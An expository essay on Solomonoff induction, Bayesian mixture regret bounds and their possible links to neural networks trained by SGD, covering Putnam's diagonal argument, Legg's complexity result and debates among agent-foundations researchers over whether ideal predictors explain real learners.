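# Ideal Bayesian prediction and practical machine learning: attempts to connect them, and why it is hard

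## Ideal prediction and trained models

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of how to predict the next item in any sequence of data. The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964. It treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the data, gives shorter programs more weight than longer ones, and predicts by averaging over all of them. No algorithm can carry out this calculation in full. In machine learning, the branch of computer science that builds working predictors from data, a neural network instead starts as one arbitrary function with adjustable numbers. A training procedure changes those numbers a little at a time until the function predicts well.

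An ideal Bayesian predictor and a trained model both take past data and return probabilities for what comes next, so one can compare them using the same score. Researchers disagree about whether they have anything deeper in common, and the success of large neural networks has made the dispute livelier. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) cites six papers since 2024 that bring up the theory in connection with deep learning, but doubts that it explains much there.

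### Prediction and log loss

A predictor sees a sequence of 0s and 1s, one symbol at a time. Before each symbol, it assigns a probability to 0 and a probability to 1. Two symbols are enough for the theory because text, images and measurements can be written in bits. Tasks that do not look like forecasting can also be treated as sequence prediction. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) treats classification as predicting the next label in a sequence of items and labels.

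Here, a hypothesis is any rule that assigns probabilities to the next observation given the earlier ones. For example, "fair coin" assigns probability 1/2 to each symbol whatever came before, and "always 0" assigns probability 1 to the symbol 0. The probability that a hypothesis ν assigns to a whole string x, written ν(x), is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each symbol of x given the symbols before it. Fair coin therefore assigns probability 1/16 to each string of four symbols.

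Log loss scores such predictions. The penalty at each step is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability assigned to the symbol that occurred. It is zero for probability 1, one bit for 1/2, three bits for 1/8, and infinite for probability 0. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the total penalty over a string x is −log₂ ν(x). Machine-learning practitioners call this quantity, usually averaged over the data, cross-entropy. The regret of one predictor against another is the first one's total loss minus the second one's.

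### The Bayesian mixture

Suppose now that several hypotheses ν₁, ν₂, ν₃ and so on are in play, possibly infinitely many, and nobody knows which to trust. A Bayesian gives each a prior weight wᵢ greater than zero, with all the weights summing to at most 1, and forms the mixture

ξ(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + w₃ν₃(x) + …

The mixture's probability that a given symbol follows x is its probability for the longer string divided by its probability for x. This equals the more familiar average of the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their posterior weights. Bayes' rule sets the posterior weight of hypothesis i after x at wᵢνᵢ(x)/ξ(x). Updating the weights after each symbol means multiplying each one by the probability its hypothesis gave that symbol, then rescaling them all to sum to 1.

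The procedure never has to choose a single hypothesis. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), by Rathmanner and Hutter, emphasizes that good prediction does not require first identifying the correct hypothesis.

How good is it? The answer takes two lines. A sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them, so for every hypothesis i and every string x

ξ(x) ≥ wᵢνᵢ(x).

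Take minus the logarithm of both sides and rearrange:

−log₂ ξ(x) − (−log₂ νᵢ(x)) ≤ log₂(1/wᵢ).

The left-hand side is the mixture's regret against hypothesis i. It is at most log₂(1/wᵢ) for a sequence of any length. The proof makes no assumption about where the data come from, so the bound holds even if an adversary picks the sequence, a case that *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) allows. If a hypothesis has weight 1/1024, the mixture's total regret against it is at most ten bits, whether the sequence has a hundred symbols or a billion.

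In a small example, the data are 0101, and the hypotheses are "alternate, starting with 0" with weight 1/8, "fair coin" with weight 1/4 and "always 0" with weight 1/4. The weights sum to 5/8, which the definition permits. One can think of the missing 3/8 as belonging to hypotheses that predict a 1 first.

| Symbol | Mixture's probability for it | Log loss (bits) | Total so far (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
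| 0 | 1/2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 3/8 | 1.42 | 2.42 |
| 0 | 5/6 | 0.26 | 2.68 |
| 1 | 9/10 | 0.15 | 2.83 |

The mixture incurs its largest loss on the second symbol, which eliminates "always 0". Until then, "always 0" had more posterior weight than "alternate". After all four symbols, "alternate" contributes 1/8 × 1 to the mixture and "fair coin" contributes 1/4 × 1/16, so ξ(0101) = 1/8 + 1/64 = 9/64. The posterior weights are 8/9 for "alternate" and 1/9 for "fair coin". The mixture therefore assigns probability 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 1/2 = 17/18 to the next symbol being 0.

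"Alternate" has zero loss on this string, so the mixture's regret against it equals the mixture's whole loss, log₂(64/9), or about 2.83 bits. The bound is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the alternation continues forever, the total approaches 3 bits but never exceeds it. The mixture's loss is already more than one bit lower than that of "fair coin", which is four bits.

A stronger conclusion follows if some hypothesis in the list, μ, generates the data. If μ has weight w, the mixture's expected extra log loss against μ, which is the KL divergence between the two, totals at most log₂(1/w) over an infinite sequence. Because this total is finite, the expected extra loss per step must approach zero, and Hutter shows that the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability one. A related bound applies to decisions. For any penalty between 0 and 1, the square root of the mixture's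 total expected penalty exceeds the square root of the best achievable total by at most a constant that depends only on w.

Most statistical models have continuous parameters, so the sum becomes an integral and the guarantee weakens a little. One example is the set of all hypotheses of the form "the next symbol differs from the last with probability q", with weight spread evenly over q between 0 and 1. Averaging over every q gives a formula that the French mathematician Laplace found for repeated trials. If k of the first n opportunities to switch were switches, the probability of another is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The string 0101 has three switches out of three, so the formula gives 4/5. On a sequence that always switches, the total loss after n opportunities is log₂(n + 1) bits, which passes 3 bits once n exceeds seven and keeps growing, but more and more slowly. The loss has no upper limit because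 the even spread puts no positive weight on exactly q = 1. In the earlier list, "Alternate" had a weight of 1/8, which limited the total loss to 3 bits.

### Solomonoff induction

The bound is tighter the more weight the prior gives to a hypothesis that predicts well, but Bayes' rule does not determine the prior weights. Spreading them evenly over every conceivable hypothesis does not work. Ebtekar and colleagues give a small example with functions that map each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. Suppose we know that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and want to predict where 0 goes. There are 19¹⁶ functions that fit the three observations, about 288 quintillion, and exactly one nineteenth of them send 0 to any given value. A Bayesian who gives all functions equal weight has therefore learned nothing about where 0 goes. To learn from the observations, the Bayesian needs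 an inductive bias, a preference among hypotheses that fit the data equally well, before seeing the data.

*A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) bases the bias on computation. It measures simplicity by program length on a fixed universal machine, which is a computer that can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of a string of a million 1s, which the phrase "one million ones" describes, and a record of a million coin tosses, which most likely needs a description about a million bits long. Changing the machine changes K by at most a constant that does not depend on the string, though for short strings that constant can dominate K.

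The weights come from the same idea. Feed the machine a random program, one fair coin toss per bit. The chance that the tosses begin with a particular program of ℓ bits is 2 to the power −ℓ, so a program one bit longer is half as likely to turn up. Solomonoff's predictor, written M, gives a string x the probability that the machine's output begins with x:

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

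(The sum counts only minimal programs, those that have produced x by the time the machine has read their last bit. Otherwise, it would also count every padded copy of a program.) This is a Bayesian mixture in which each program is a hypothesis that predicts its own output with certainty. Hutter shows that it agrees, up to a constant factor, with a mixture of all sources whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, so probabilistic hypotheses need no separate treatment. In that second mixture, source ν has weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that specifies ν.

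The results proved for mixtures now apply. Suppose that on some machine a program that prints 01 forever is 20 bits long. Its weight is about one in a million, and the predictor's total loss on that sequence is at most 20 bits. For the digits of π, or any other sequence that a program can generate, the loss is likewise at most the length of the program. If the data come from a random source μ whose probabilities a program can compute, the expected extra log loss over all time is at most K(μ) bits, up to a constant. Hutter states the result in terms of the squared Hellinger distance, which measures the gap between two sets of probabilities and is zero when they agree. The expected distances, summed over an infinite sequence, total at most K(μ) ln 2.

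These guarantees came later than the definition. Solomonoff warned in the abstract of his 1964 paper that it contained few rigorous results, and the first error bound came fourteen years later, according to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*. It limits the total mean squared difference between his predictions and the true probabilities, and the limit is set by the source's Kolmogorov complexity.

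Hutter proves that if a short program can compute the weights, they cannot give any source much more weight than 2^(−K) does, so another such choice could do better only by a constant. He adds that for most sources of a given complexity, a number of errors of that order is unavoidable.

The bound limits the total error but, as Lattimore and Hutter remark, does not indicate when the errors will occur. It can also be very loose. Hutter imagines a sequence that repeats one picture whose shortest description is a million bits long. The bound allows roughly a million errors, which is of little use to someone who has already seen the picture twice. A sharper bound counts only the complexity that remains once the past data are known, and limits the errors after the first picture to a small constant.

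The larger obstacle is that no algorithm can compute M. Doing so would require knowing which programs eventually print the observed string, but some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general method can identify them. A computer can approach M(x) from below by running more programs for longer, but it can never determine how close it is.

AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter proposed in 2000, combines Solomonoff induction with planning. It considers every program that might describe its environment, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward under that weighting. Lattimore and Hutter present it as the equivalent of Solomonoff induction for learning from rewards rather than predicting sequences.

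### Training a neural network

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, and θ denotes the full list of them. Large language models have billions of parameters. The network takes an input, such as the text so far, and applies layers of arithmetic to produce an output, such as a probability for each possible next word. The setting of θ determines the function, so each setting is a hypothesis in the sense used above. Machine-learning researchers call it a model.

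Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the current model does on the data. For a language model, this is the log loss on the next token (a word or piece of a word), averaged over a large amount of text. The theory uses the same score, but in a different way.

The standard method is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, along with a family of refinements that share its outline. Set the parameters to small random values. Draw a small random batch of the data, and compute the loss of the current model on that batch. Compute the gradient as well, which is the slope of the loss in each parameter: how fast the loss would rise if that one number went up slightly while the others stayed put. Then move every parameter a short distance against its slope,

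new θ = old θ − η × gradient,

where η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. Draw another batch and repeat, for thousands or millions of steps. When the loss stops improving or the computing budget runs out, keep the last θ, or whichever recent one did best on data held back for checking. That is the trained model. The earlier settings have done their work, and the finished system does not consult them.

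The family of switching hypotheses is small enough to work through the comparison by hand. A single parameter θ sets the probability of a switch through the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0 the model is the fair coin. It approaches strict alternation when θ is large and positive, and endless repetition when θ is large and negative, which after an opening 0 means "always 0". These are the three hypotheses from the earlier example.

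If SGD starts at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 1 and natural logarithms in the loss, and takes one step for each of the three switches in 0101, the first step raises θ to 0.5 and the probability of a switch to 0.62. The second step raises that probability to 0.71, and the third raises it to 0.76. With a learning rate of 2, the probability after three steps is 0.87.

The mixture over three hypotheses gave 17/18, and the mixture over all values of q gave 4/5. The data and the stated weights fully determine both numbers. SGD's answer also depends on where it began, how long its steps were and when it stopped. Those choices act as an inductive bias, though nobody wrote them down as one. The run also never examined the left half of the line, because the slope at zero sent SGD to the right.

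Following the slope causes few problems when there is one parameter and the curve has a single hump or valley. A real network has many interacting parameters, and training leaves almost all of their possible settings unexamined. A network with a billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings. A training run of a million steps computes the loss at a million of them, each close to the last, using a sample of the data each time. Some practitioners train several networks and average their predictions, which adds a few more paths through the possible settings.

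Ebtekar and colleagues attribute the difference to resources, because a learner with unlimited computation can fix weights for every program at the outset, while any realistic learner has to find candidates as it goes. The first line of the regret bound's proof holds because the mixture contains a share wᵢ of every hypothesis, including those that looked hopeless early on, and any of them can dominate the mixture once the data favour it. Solomonoff induction scores every hypothesis, whereas SGD follows a narrow path through them and returns the last one, which contains no share of the hypotheses the path missed.

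## Why a link between them would count in a theory's favour

Although Solomonoff induction and SGD work very differently, their predictions can be close. The mixture of three hypotheses gave a probability of 17/18 for a 0 after 0101, and SGD with the larger learning rate gave 0.87. Researchers use "connection" for anything from a similarity like this to a mathematical derivation, and some of these would tell us far more than others.

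### Four kinds of link

The weakest kind of link is that two predictors give similar probabilities on the sequences somebody has tried. This doesn't guarantee that they will agree on other sequences. Suppose the alternation in the earlier example continues for 100 switches and then one symbol repeats. The repeat rules out "alternate", so the mixture is left with only "fair coin" and gives the next switch a probability of 1/2. SGD moves its parameter back by one step and still gives the next switch a probability of about 0.96.

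A shared inductive bias is a stronger link. To look for one, a researcher can train a network many times from different random starting points, count how often training produces each function, and compare the counts with the Bayesian posterior. The strength of the preference for shorter programs also matters. Solomonoff's weights halve with each extra bit of program length. A learner whose weights fall by a factor of only 1.1 per bit also prefers shorter programs, but the number of bit strings doubles with each extra bit, so the long programs together outweigh the short ones. If this learner considers every string up to some large maximum length, about 95% of its total weight lies on the five greatest lengths.

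An approximation with an error bound also covers sequences that nobody has tried. Suppose that on every string x a practical predictor ρ loses at most ε bits more than the mixture ξ:

−log₂ ρ(x) ≤ −log₂ ξ(x) + ε.

Adding the mixture's own regret bound gives, for every hypothesis i,

−log₂ ρ(x) ≤ −log₂ νᵢ(x) + log₂(1/wᵢ) + ε.

The practical predictor therefore has the same guarantee as the mixture, with ε bits added to the bound. If ε is 5, its total regret against a hypothesis of weight 1/1024 is at most 15 bits. The guarantee is still useful if ε grows with the length of the sequence, as long as it grows more slowly than the length.

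The strongest link is a derivation of the practical algorithm from the ideal. Laplace's formula from the previous section is a small example. A program needs only two counters to compute (k + 1)/(n + 2), yet its predictions exactly match those of a mixture over infinitely many switching hypotheses. The derivation also explains why the formula contains the 1 and the 2, which measuring its performance would not.

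### What makes a link elegant

An exact link between a learner and Bayesian prediction can still be uninformative. Any predictor ρ, even a network that SGD updates after each symbol, is itself a hypothesis. If that hypothesis gets a prior weight of 1, the resulting Bayesian mixture agrees with ρ on every string. Every learner, including one that ignores the data, is therefore Bayesian under some prior.

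Solomonoff induction leaves less freedom because program length fixes the weights, but someone still has to choose the universal machine. On a machine designed to give a computable ρ a one-bit description, the Solomonoff mixture's log loss exceeds ρ's by at most one bit on any sequence. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) describes a similar trick for agents. Any agent's behaviour is optimal, whatever its prior, if its goal is taken to be doing exactly what it does. Kosoy nevertheless argues that an agent's goals can be inferred from its behaviour.

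An elegant link has to rule out these tricks. It should need few assumptions, none of them chosen after the fact to fit the algorithm. It should also yield some prediction that its authors did not put in. The prior with all its weight on ρ fails this test, since it takes as many bits to describe as ρ does and has no consequences for any other learner. In a discussion of *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy*, an online post about theoretical work on agents, the post's author similarly argued that theorists should state their assumptions explicitly, ideally as axioms, instead of working backwards from an abstraction.

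Solomonoff's definition has the advantage that it dates from 1964, so nobody designed it to fit large neural networks. But researchers can still choose which version of the theory to use, which universal machine to use, and which features of a network to compare. A link deserves more credit if they make those choices before seeing the results.

### The argument from success

The argument for treating a good link as evidence has three premises:

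1. A correct theory of learning should cover the learners that work.
2. People found those learners largely without the theory, so agreement between them is independent evidence.
3. A theory that covers known learners deserves more trust about systems that nobody has built yet.

Kosoy, whose research programme seeks a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, gives a broader version of this reasoning. If a theory built from plausible assumptions is rich, has synergy with other bodies of knowledge, explains things and is useful in practice, each of these is evidence that it is on the right track. Kosoy makes this argument in defence of expected utility, the idea that a rational agent picks the action with the best average outcome. Kosoy counts the mathematical derivation of this idea from a few natural assumptions about consistent preferences as evidence for it, but gives more weight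 to the large body of work it supports, including control theory, game theory and the theory of reinforcement learning.

By the same standard, a link to neural networks would count as synergy, and also as usefulness if it helped engineers build or check a network. Kosoy thinks it plausible that deep learning, which trains networks with many layers, already works as a learning algorithm for a "frugal universal prior". Such a prior would favour hypotheses with short descriptions, be rich enough to describe the real world and still allow efficient learning. So far, no prior that has been proven to allow efficient learning also has both of the other properties. If Kosoy is right, theorists could discover such a prior by studying the networks.

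### Whether an ideal has to describe real learners

The AI researcher Richard Ngo denies that we can learn much about real reasoners from an ideal one. *Against strong bayesianism* (Ngo, 2020) criticises the philosophical view that Bayesian inference defines ideal rationality and explains why other ways of reasoning work, to the extent that they do. It does not object to Bayesian statistics.

Ngo begins with Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that consists solely of a gigantic lookup table. Suppose the table contains the best action for every sequence of inputs that takes less than a million years to observe. The machine would act like an ideal superintelligence for a million years, but studying it would be a poor way to learn about intelligence, because it only looks up answers. Ngo argues that Solomonoff induction has the same defect. An ideal Bayesian simulates every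 logically possible universe, and he sees little reason to expect that studying this will help us understand thinking just because the two look alike in the infinite limit.

Ngo then imagines a literal-minded woman, Alice, who tries to become more like an ideal Bayesian. An ideal Bayesian considers every hypothesis, so Alice asks whether she should think about evil demons. An ideal Bayesian also gains nothing by predicting events in advance, because it can update just as well afterwards, so she asks whether to stop testing her beliefs. Her friend Bob has to talk her out of each idea. Non-Bayesian statisticians also give the advice that remains, such as starting from base rates and changing one's mind when the evidence changes. Ngo concludes that each piece of advice would be just as useful, and better justified, if it had to be defended on its own merits.

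One commenter on the post compared Bayesianism to a machine with a record of producing useful tools, and thought it odd to ignore that record when judging a tool. A reply gave two reasons why the record might be uninformative. People may be overlooking other things the machine produced, or the tools may have come from somewhere else and been linked to the machine "post-hoc". The second reason is the earlier worry about flexibility. If people can redescribe any successful method as Bayesian afterwards, its success does not support Bayesianism.

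Another comment describes how Bayesian theory helped find an error in a large corporation's spelling and grammar checker. The commenter was reading the checker's code, which many people had altered over the years, and realised that it was combining a prior with evidence. Bayes' rule gives an exponent of 1 both to the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true and to its probability if the hypothesis is false. Engineers had instead fitted the two exponents to data and got two different values. The commenter could think of no good reason for the difference, investigated, and found that the test data overlapped with the training data, which made the fit look better than it was. Correcting the evaluation and fixing the exponents improved the checker's performance. In the final version, the exponents were equal but still not 1. This is a single, unverified recollection, but the engineers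 had missed the error, and nobody had built the checker to confirm the theory.

A third commenter defended Solomonoff induction by comparing it with the Carnot engine, the theoretical heat engine of maximum efficiency. Thermodynamic equations alone can't improve a car, but a good engine designer knows about the Carnot engine. The analogy holds up well mathematically, because no learner with a short program can do much better than Solomonoff's predictor. Suppose a learner consists of a neural network and the program that trains it, and the program is 10 kilobytes, or 80,000 bits, long. Over any sequence, Solomonoff's predictor loses at most 80,000 bits more than this learner, up to a constant. If the network reads a trillion tokens and loses two bits on each, 80,000 bits is four parts in a hundred million of its total loss.

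However, Carnot's limit applies to bad engines as well as good ones. Similarly, the bound on Solomonoff's predictor holds for any learner with a short program, even one that guesses at random, so it cannot explain why SGD works when so many other procedures fail. A theory that covers working learners in the sense of the first premise has to distinguish them from those that don't work.

Kosoy, who works on the theoretical side, raises another difficulty. A Bayes-optimal agent does well on average over many possible universes, but we observe only one. Without a guarantee for each universe, it is unclear why such an agent should do especially well in ours, or why the algorithms that succeed in ours should be Bayes-optimal. For prediction, the regret bound provides such a guarantee because it holds for every sequence.

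There is no equivalent for agents that act. Kosoy's example has two environments. In one, action A leads permanently to a good state and action B to a bad one, while in the other the results are reversed. An agent that does not know which environment it is in may make a mistake on its first move that no later learning can undo. The first premise is therefore more secure for predictors than for agents.

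### How much agreement proves

Agreement between a network and an ideal predictor is strong evidence only if they could easily have disagreed. Engineers developed neural networks largely without Solomonoff's theory, but language models and the ideal predictor are both scored by log loss. Over a long sequence, any predictor with nearly the lowest possible log loss must usually give probabilities close to the true ones. Two such predictors will therefore usually give similar probabilities, even if they work very differently.

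Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*, makes this point with the example of an exam. Two students who give the same wrong answer are more likely to have cheated than two who give the same right answer. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each student has a 90% chance of choosing the right answer and a 2.5% chance of choosing each of four wrong ones. Both are right 81% of the time if they work independently and 90% of the time if one copies from the other, so a shared right answer raises the odds of copying by a factor of only 1.1. Both choose a particular wrong answer 0.0625% of the time if they work independently and 2.5% of the time if one copies, so sharing that answer raises the odds by a factor of 40.

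Fleig-Goldstein concludes that the useful evidence in cognitive science comes from where people depart from an optimal model. He compares this approach with the study of gravity after Newton. Astronomers calculated the orbits that Newton's law predicted, looked for discrepancies and tried to find physical causes for them. One discrepancy in the motions of Jupiter and Saturn came from an interaction between the two planets that earlier calculations had left out. Including it revealed another discrepancy in the orbit of Uranus, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846.

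His main psychological example is categorisation. In 1990, the psychologist John Anderson worked out how an ideal reasoner would learn which insects sting. It would consider every possible way of grouping the insects seen so far, calculate how well each grouping predicted their visible features, and update each grouping's probability by Bayes' rule. This takes far too much computation for realistic problems, so Anderson proposed that people settle on the most probable grouping after each insect and consider only ways of extending it to include the next one.

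Sanborn, Griffiths and Navarro thought that choice was arbitrary and compared several approximations. One was the particle filter, which keeps a limited number of groupings, called particles, chosen at random in proportion to their probability. A filter with 100 particles came fairly close to the ideal, but one with a single particle matched people best.

The single-particle filter also reproduced two human departures from the ideal. People's answers depend on the order in which they see the examples. And if the ideal model gives a grouping a 10% probability, about 10% of people choose it, whereas an ideal reasoner would always choose the most probable grouping. The philosopher Thomas Icard ran simulations that put no penalty on computation, and ten particles did better than fewer. So if people who behave like the single-particle filter are making the best use of limited resources, the burden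 of computing a second particle must outweigh the gain from it. Icard put that gain at 1–2% of the difference in payoff between a correct and an incorrect prediction.

This reasoning could become circular, because one can always invent a cost to explain a discrepancy. Fleig-Goldstein therefore requires a cost inferred from one discrepancy to improve predictions elsewhere, but he leaves testing Icard's costs this way to future research. He also acknowledges that many causes can usually explain the same discrepancy.

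If a neural network predicts as well as the ideal on an easy sequence, that is weak evidence of a link between them, because other methods could make the same predictions. Stronger evidence would be a specific error by the network that follows from the ideal with a stated limit on its computation, especially if the same limit also predicted errors in other tasks.

### From known systems to new ones

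How well the third premise holds depends on the kind of link. A resemblance on tested sequences gives little reason to expect the same from a network ten times larger, whereas an error bound applies to any system that meets its assumptions. Kosoy compares such a bound to a proof that a protocol is secure. The proof does not protect somebody who uses their birthday as a password, but it reduces the problem to checking the assumptions. Kosoy argues that experiments cannot replace theory, because without a theory it is very hard to know whether results will carry over to new domains, scales, architectures and algorithms. Kosoy sees a hint in human history that general guarantees exist, since evolution selected people who could gather berries and run away from lions, and their descendants can write code and design rockets.

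Such guarantees are possible only if learning follows fairly general laws, and Ngo used to doubt that it does. He contrasted momentum, which physicists define with a short equation, with evolutionary fitness. Biologists need the concept of fitness, but it depends on so many details of an organism's body and surroundings that nobody can write a simple formula for it. Ngo expected intelligence to be more like fitness, and he called the opposing view "rationality realism".

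The dispute resumed in the comments on Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025), which defends trying to understand agents almost purely through mathematics. Altair found it hard even to think of an experiment that would be relevant to his current work. He compared the field to the theory of computation, which made progress without experiments once it had the right definitions. People invented programming languages capable of any computation before they built machines that could run them, and much of the theory of quantum computing also preceded the hardware.

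An anonymous critic replied that people remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the far larger amount that did not. Computation may also be unusual in having such a neat definition. The critic pointed out that researchers can already test their theories on humans and on cheap, somewhat agentic AI models. Another commenter answered that most experiments produce nothing useful either, and that abstract thought contributed a great deal to Galileo's relativity, information theory and Turing machines.

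Two others questioned Altair's claim that Alan Turing developed his theory to build better computers. As they understood it, Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics, and Altair conceded that he was not very confident in his version. The correction strengthens the second premise in Turing's case, because a theory he devised for a question in logic turned out to describe machines it was not designed to fit.

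The commenter Nate Showell compared agent foundations with string theory, which tries to explain all particles and forces in terms of tiny vibrating strings. He argued that both fields choose subjects that experiments can't reach, extreme energies for string theory and idealised superintelligent systems for agent foundations, and use the real world mainly as a target for overfitting their models. Altair answered that he wanted a theory of agency in general, one that could make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. Showell replied that he had been describing the field's method rather than its goal, and asked to see the predictions. He had come to doubt that the ideal models were relevant because the field had persistently failed to connect them to real systems.

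Altair had no prediction to offer because, he said, after a little over three years of work he did not yet have a theory that made strong claims. Cole Wyeth, another researcher in the field, had predicted that language models would be reasonably good at predicting sequences drawn from Solomonoff's distribution through in-context learning, which means adapting to the sequence in front of them without changing their parameters. He reported that they were, without special training for the task, though he described the connection as very loose.

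This meets part of Showell's challenge, since Wyeth made the prediction about existing systems in advance. But the resemblance is only in behaviour, and someone who had never heard of Solomonoff could have expected a model trained on a vast range of text to do fairly well on many kinds of sequence. A prediction that distinguished Solomonoff's theory from that simpler explanation would be stronger evidence for the theory.

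Ngo also said in the discussion that he had changed his position dramatically and now held something very close to rationality realism. He did not say there whether he had also changed his mind about strong Bayesianism. The first change does not imply the second, since someone can believe that intelligence has simple laws and still doubt that studying Solomonoff induction will reveal them.

### If nobody finds a link

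Showell's doubt is reasonable, but its strength depends on how likely a link was to appear if the theory were right. Suppose a correct theory of real learners had a 30% chance of yielding a good link by now, and a mistaken one had a 5% chance of yielding one by luck. Finding a link would multiply the odds in the theory's favour by six. Failing to find one would multiply them by 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74, a much smaller change. If researchers had searched so thoroughly that a correct theory would have yielded a link 90% of the time, failure would cut the odds to about a tenth. Nobody knows the real numbers, but networks are hard to analyse, so a lack of results after a modest search is weak evidence against the theory.

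A failure of this kind would not affect the regret bound, which is a theorem about mixtures and holds whether or not any network resembles one. It also would not show that neural networks learn badly or that no theory can explain them. Fleig-Goldstein points out that the best way to use limited resources may be a computation that does not approximate the unlimited ideal. In that case, a network could make excellent use of its computing power and have no useful link to Solomonoff induction. Failure would then count against the idea that one can understand real learners by starting from an unlimited learner and adding constraints.

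Kosoy expects that even an unsuccessful attempt to build a theory would probably teach us something. There is a precedent in the study of gravity. Astronomers learned about the masses and motions of the planets by assuming that Newton's theory was exactly right, and they kept that knowledge when Einstein's theory replaced it.

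## Why universal prediction cannot be both computable and simple

In 1963, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that no computable predictor eventually does well on every pattern a computer can generate. No program can match Solomonoff induction exactly, so the most direct way to connect it with working learners would be to write a program that approximates it. Putnam's proof means that any such program will fail to do well on some of these patterns.

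### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam was criticising Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which sought formal rules for how strongly evidence supports a prediction. His argument takes any computable predictor and constructs a sequence on which it fails:

1. Run the predictor before any symbols have appeared, and note the probabilities it gives to 0 and 1.
2. Write down the symbol with the lower probability, or 0 if the two are equal.
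3. Run the predictor on everything written so far, note its new probabilities, and return to step 2.

A program can follow these steps using only the predictor's code and a short loop around it, so the sequence is computable. But the predictor never gives the next symbol a probability above 1/2, so it loses at least one bit per symbol, which is no better than treating the sequence as coin tosses. A rival that runs the three steps itself loses nothing, so the predictor's regret against it is at least n bits after n symbols.

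The resulting sequence can be very simple. For example, Laplace's formula gives another switch a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k switches in n opportunities. If the first symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the rule for ties makes the first two symbols 0. The formula then gives a switch a probability of 1/3, so the third symbol is 1, the less likely symbol. The next probability is 1/2, and the rule for ties gives 0. Continuing in this way produces 001000100010…, which repeats 0010. The pattern is easy to spot, but the formula never gives the correct next symbol a probability above 1/2.

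Mixing the formula with the hypothesis "repeat 0010" would fix this failure. But the new mixture is still computable, so the same three steps produce another sequence on which it fails.

A mixture over all computable predictors has a regret of at most log₂(1/w) against each of them, including the rival that runs the three steps. This bound is consistent with Putnam's result because the mixture is not computable. Computing it would require a list of exactly those programs that always deliver a prediction, and no program can produce that list.

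### Two demands on a universal predictor

Sterkenburg interprets Putnam's argument as a conflict between two plausible demands. A universal predictor should do well on every computable pattern and should itself be computable, but no predictor meets both demands.

The first demand could be a claim about nature, that every sequence we meet comes from some computable process. This claim is hard to defend. The statistician Mark Schervish joked that nature, as far as he knew, did not have statisticians' computational limits. Sterkenburg also considers a weaker version that concerns only the methods people can use. If every usable method is a program, a predictor that does about as well as every program succeeds whenever any usable method does. But the mixture over all programs is not computable, so on this version it is not a usable method.

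The Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin, who made Solomonoff's theory rigorous around 1970, enlarged the class of hypotheses to include programs that may stop producing output. The probabilities of 0 and 1 under such a hypothesis can add up to less than 1, and a computer can only approximate them from below. A program can list all the hypotheses in this larger class, and a mixture over them is also in the class. This seems to avoid Putnam's problem, because the universal predictor is now one of the methods it competes with.

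Sterkenburg points out that the problem returns when we ask for a prediction, which is a ratio of two probabilities. A computer can approximate both probabilities from below, but their ratio may go up or down as the approximations improve. To prove that no other method can approximate the prediction from below, suppose one could. We could then write 1s until the approximation shows that another 1 has a probability above 1/2, write a 0, and repeat. Each run of 1s must end, because the predictor's probabilities converge to the truth on every computable sequence, including any that continues with 1s forever. The result is a computable sequence with infinitely many 0s, each of which appears when the predictor gives a 1 more than 1/2. This contradicts the convergence, so no such method exists.

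The predictor can only be approximated, by a series of calculations that eventually settles on the right prediction. There is no way to tell when it has settled, and a later approximation may be worse than an earlier one, so anyone who uses the predictor must decide when to stop calculating. If a program makes that decision, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's three steps show that it is not universal. Enlarging the class of methods again does not help because, as Sterkenburg shows, a version of the argument works at every higher level.

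Some defenders see Levin's definition as the best compromise between the two demands. Sterkenburg replies that one could just as well say it fails both. His reply is fair if the demands are strict requirements, but we can learn little from Putnam's argument about how often a computable predictor will fail in practice. The sequence that defeats a weak predictor can be as simple as 0010 repeated. The text that defeats a good language model in the same way would use the least probable token at every step, unlike anything people write.

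### Why a powerful predictor has to be complex

Putnam's argument also implies a limit on how simple a powerful predictor can be. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) allowed predictors unlimited time, memory and data. His predictors guess the next symbol instead of giving probabilities, and they count as learning a sequence if they eventually stop making mistakes.

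A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, a program that looks for repetition can learn any sequence that repeats a block, even a block of a million random bits. But Legg proved that a predictor that learns every sequence with a Kolmogorov complexity of up to n bits must have a complexity of at least n bits, up to a constant.

The proof uses Putnam's construction to build a sequence on which such a predictor, p, is always wrong. The program for this sequence is p plus a short loop, so the sequence is at most a constant number of bits more complex than p. Since p learns every sequence of complexity up to n but not this one, this sequence must have complexity above n. The complexity of p is therefore at least n minus a constant.

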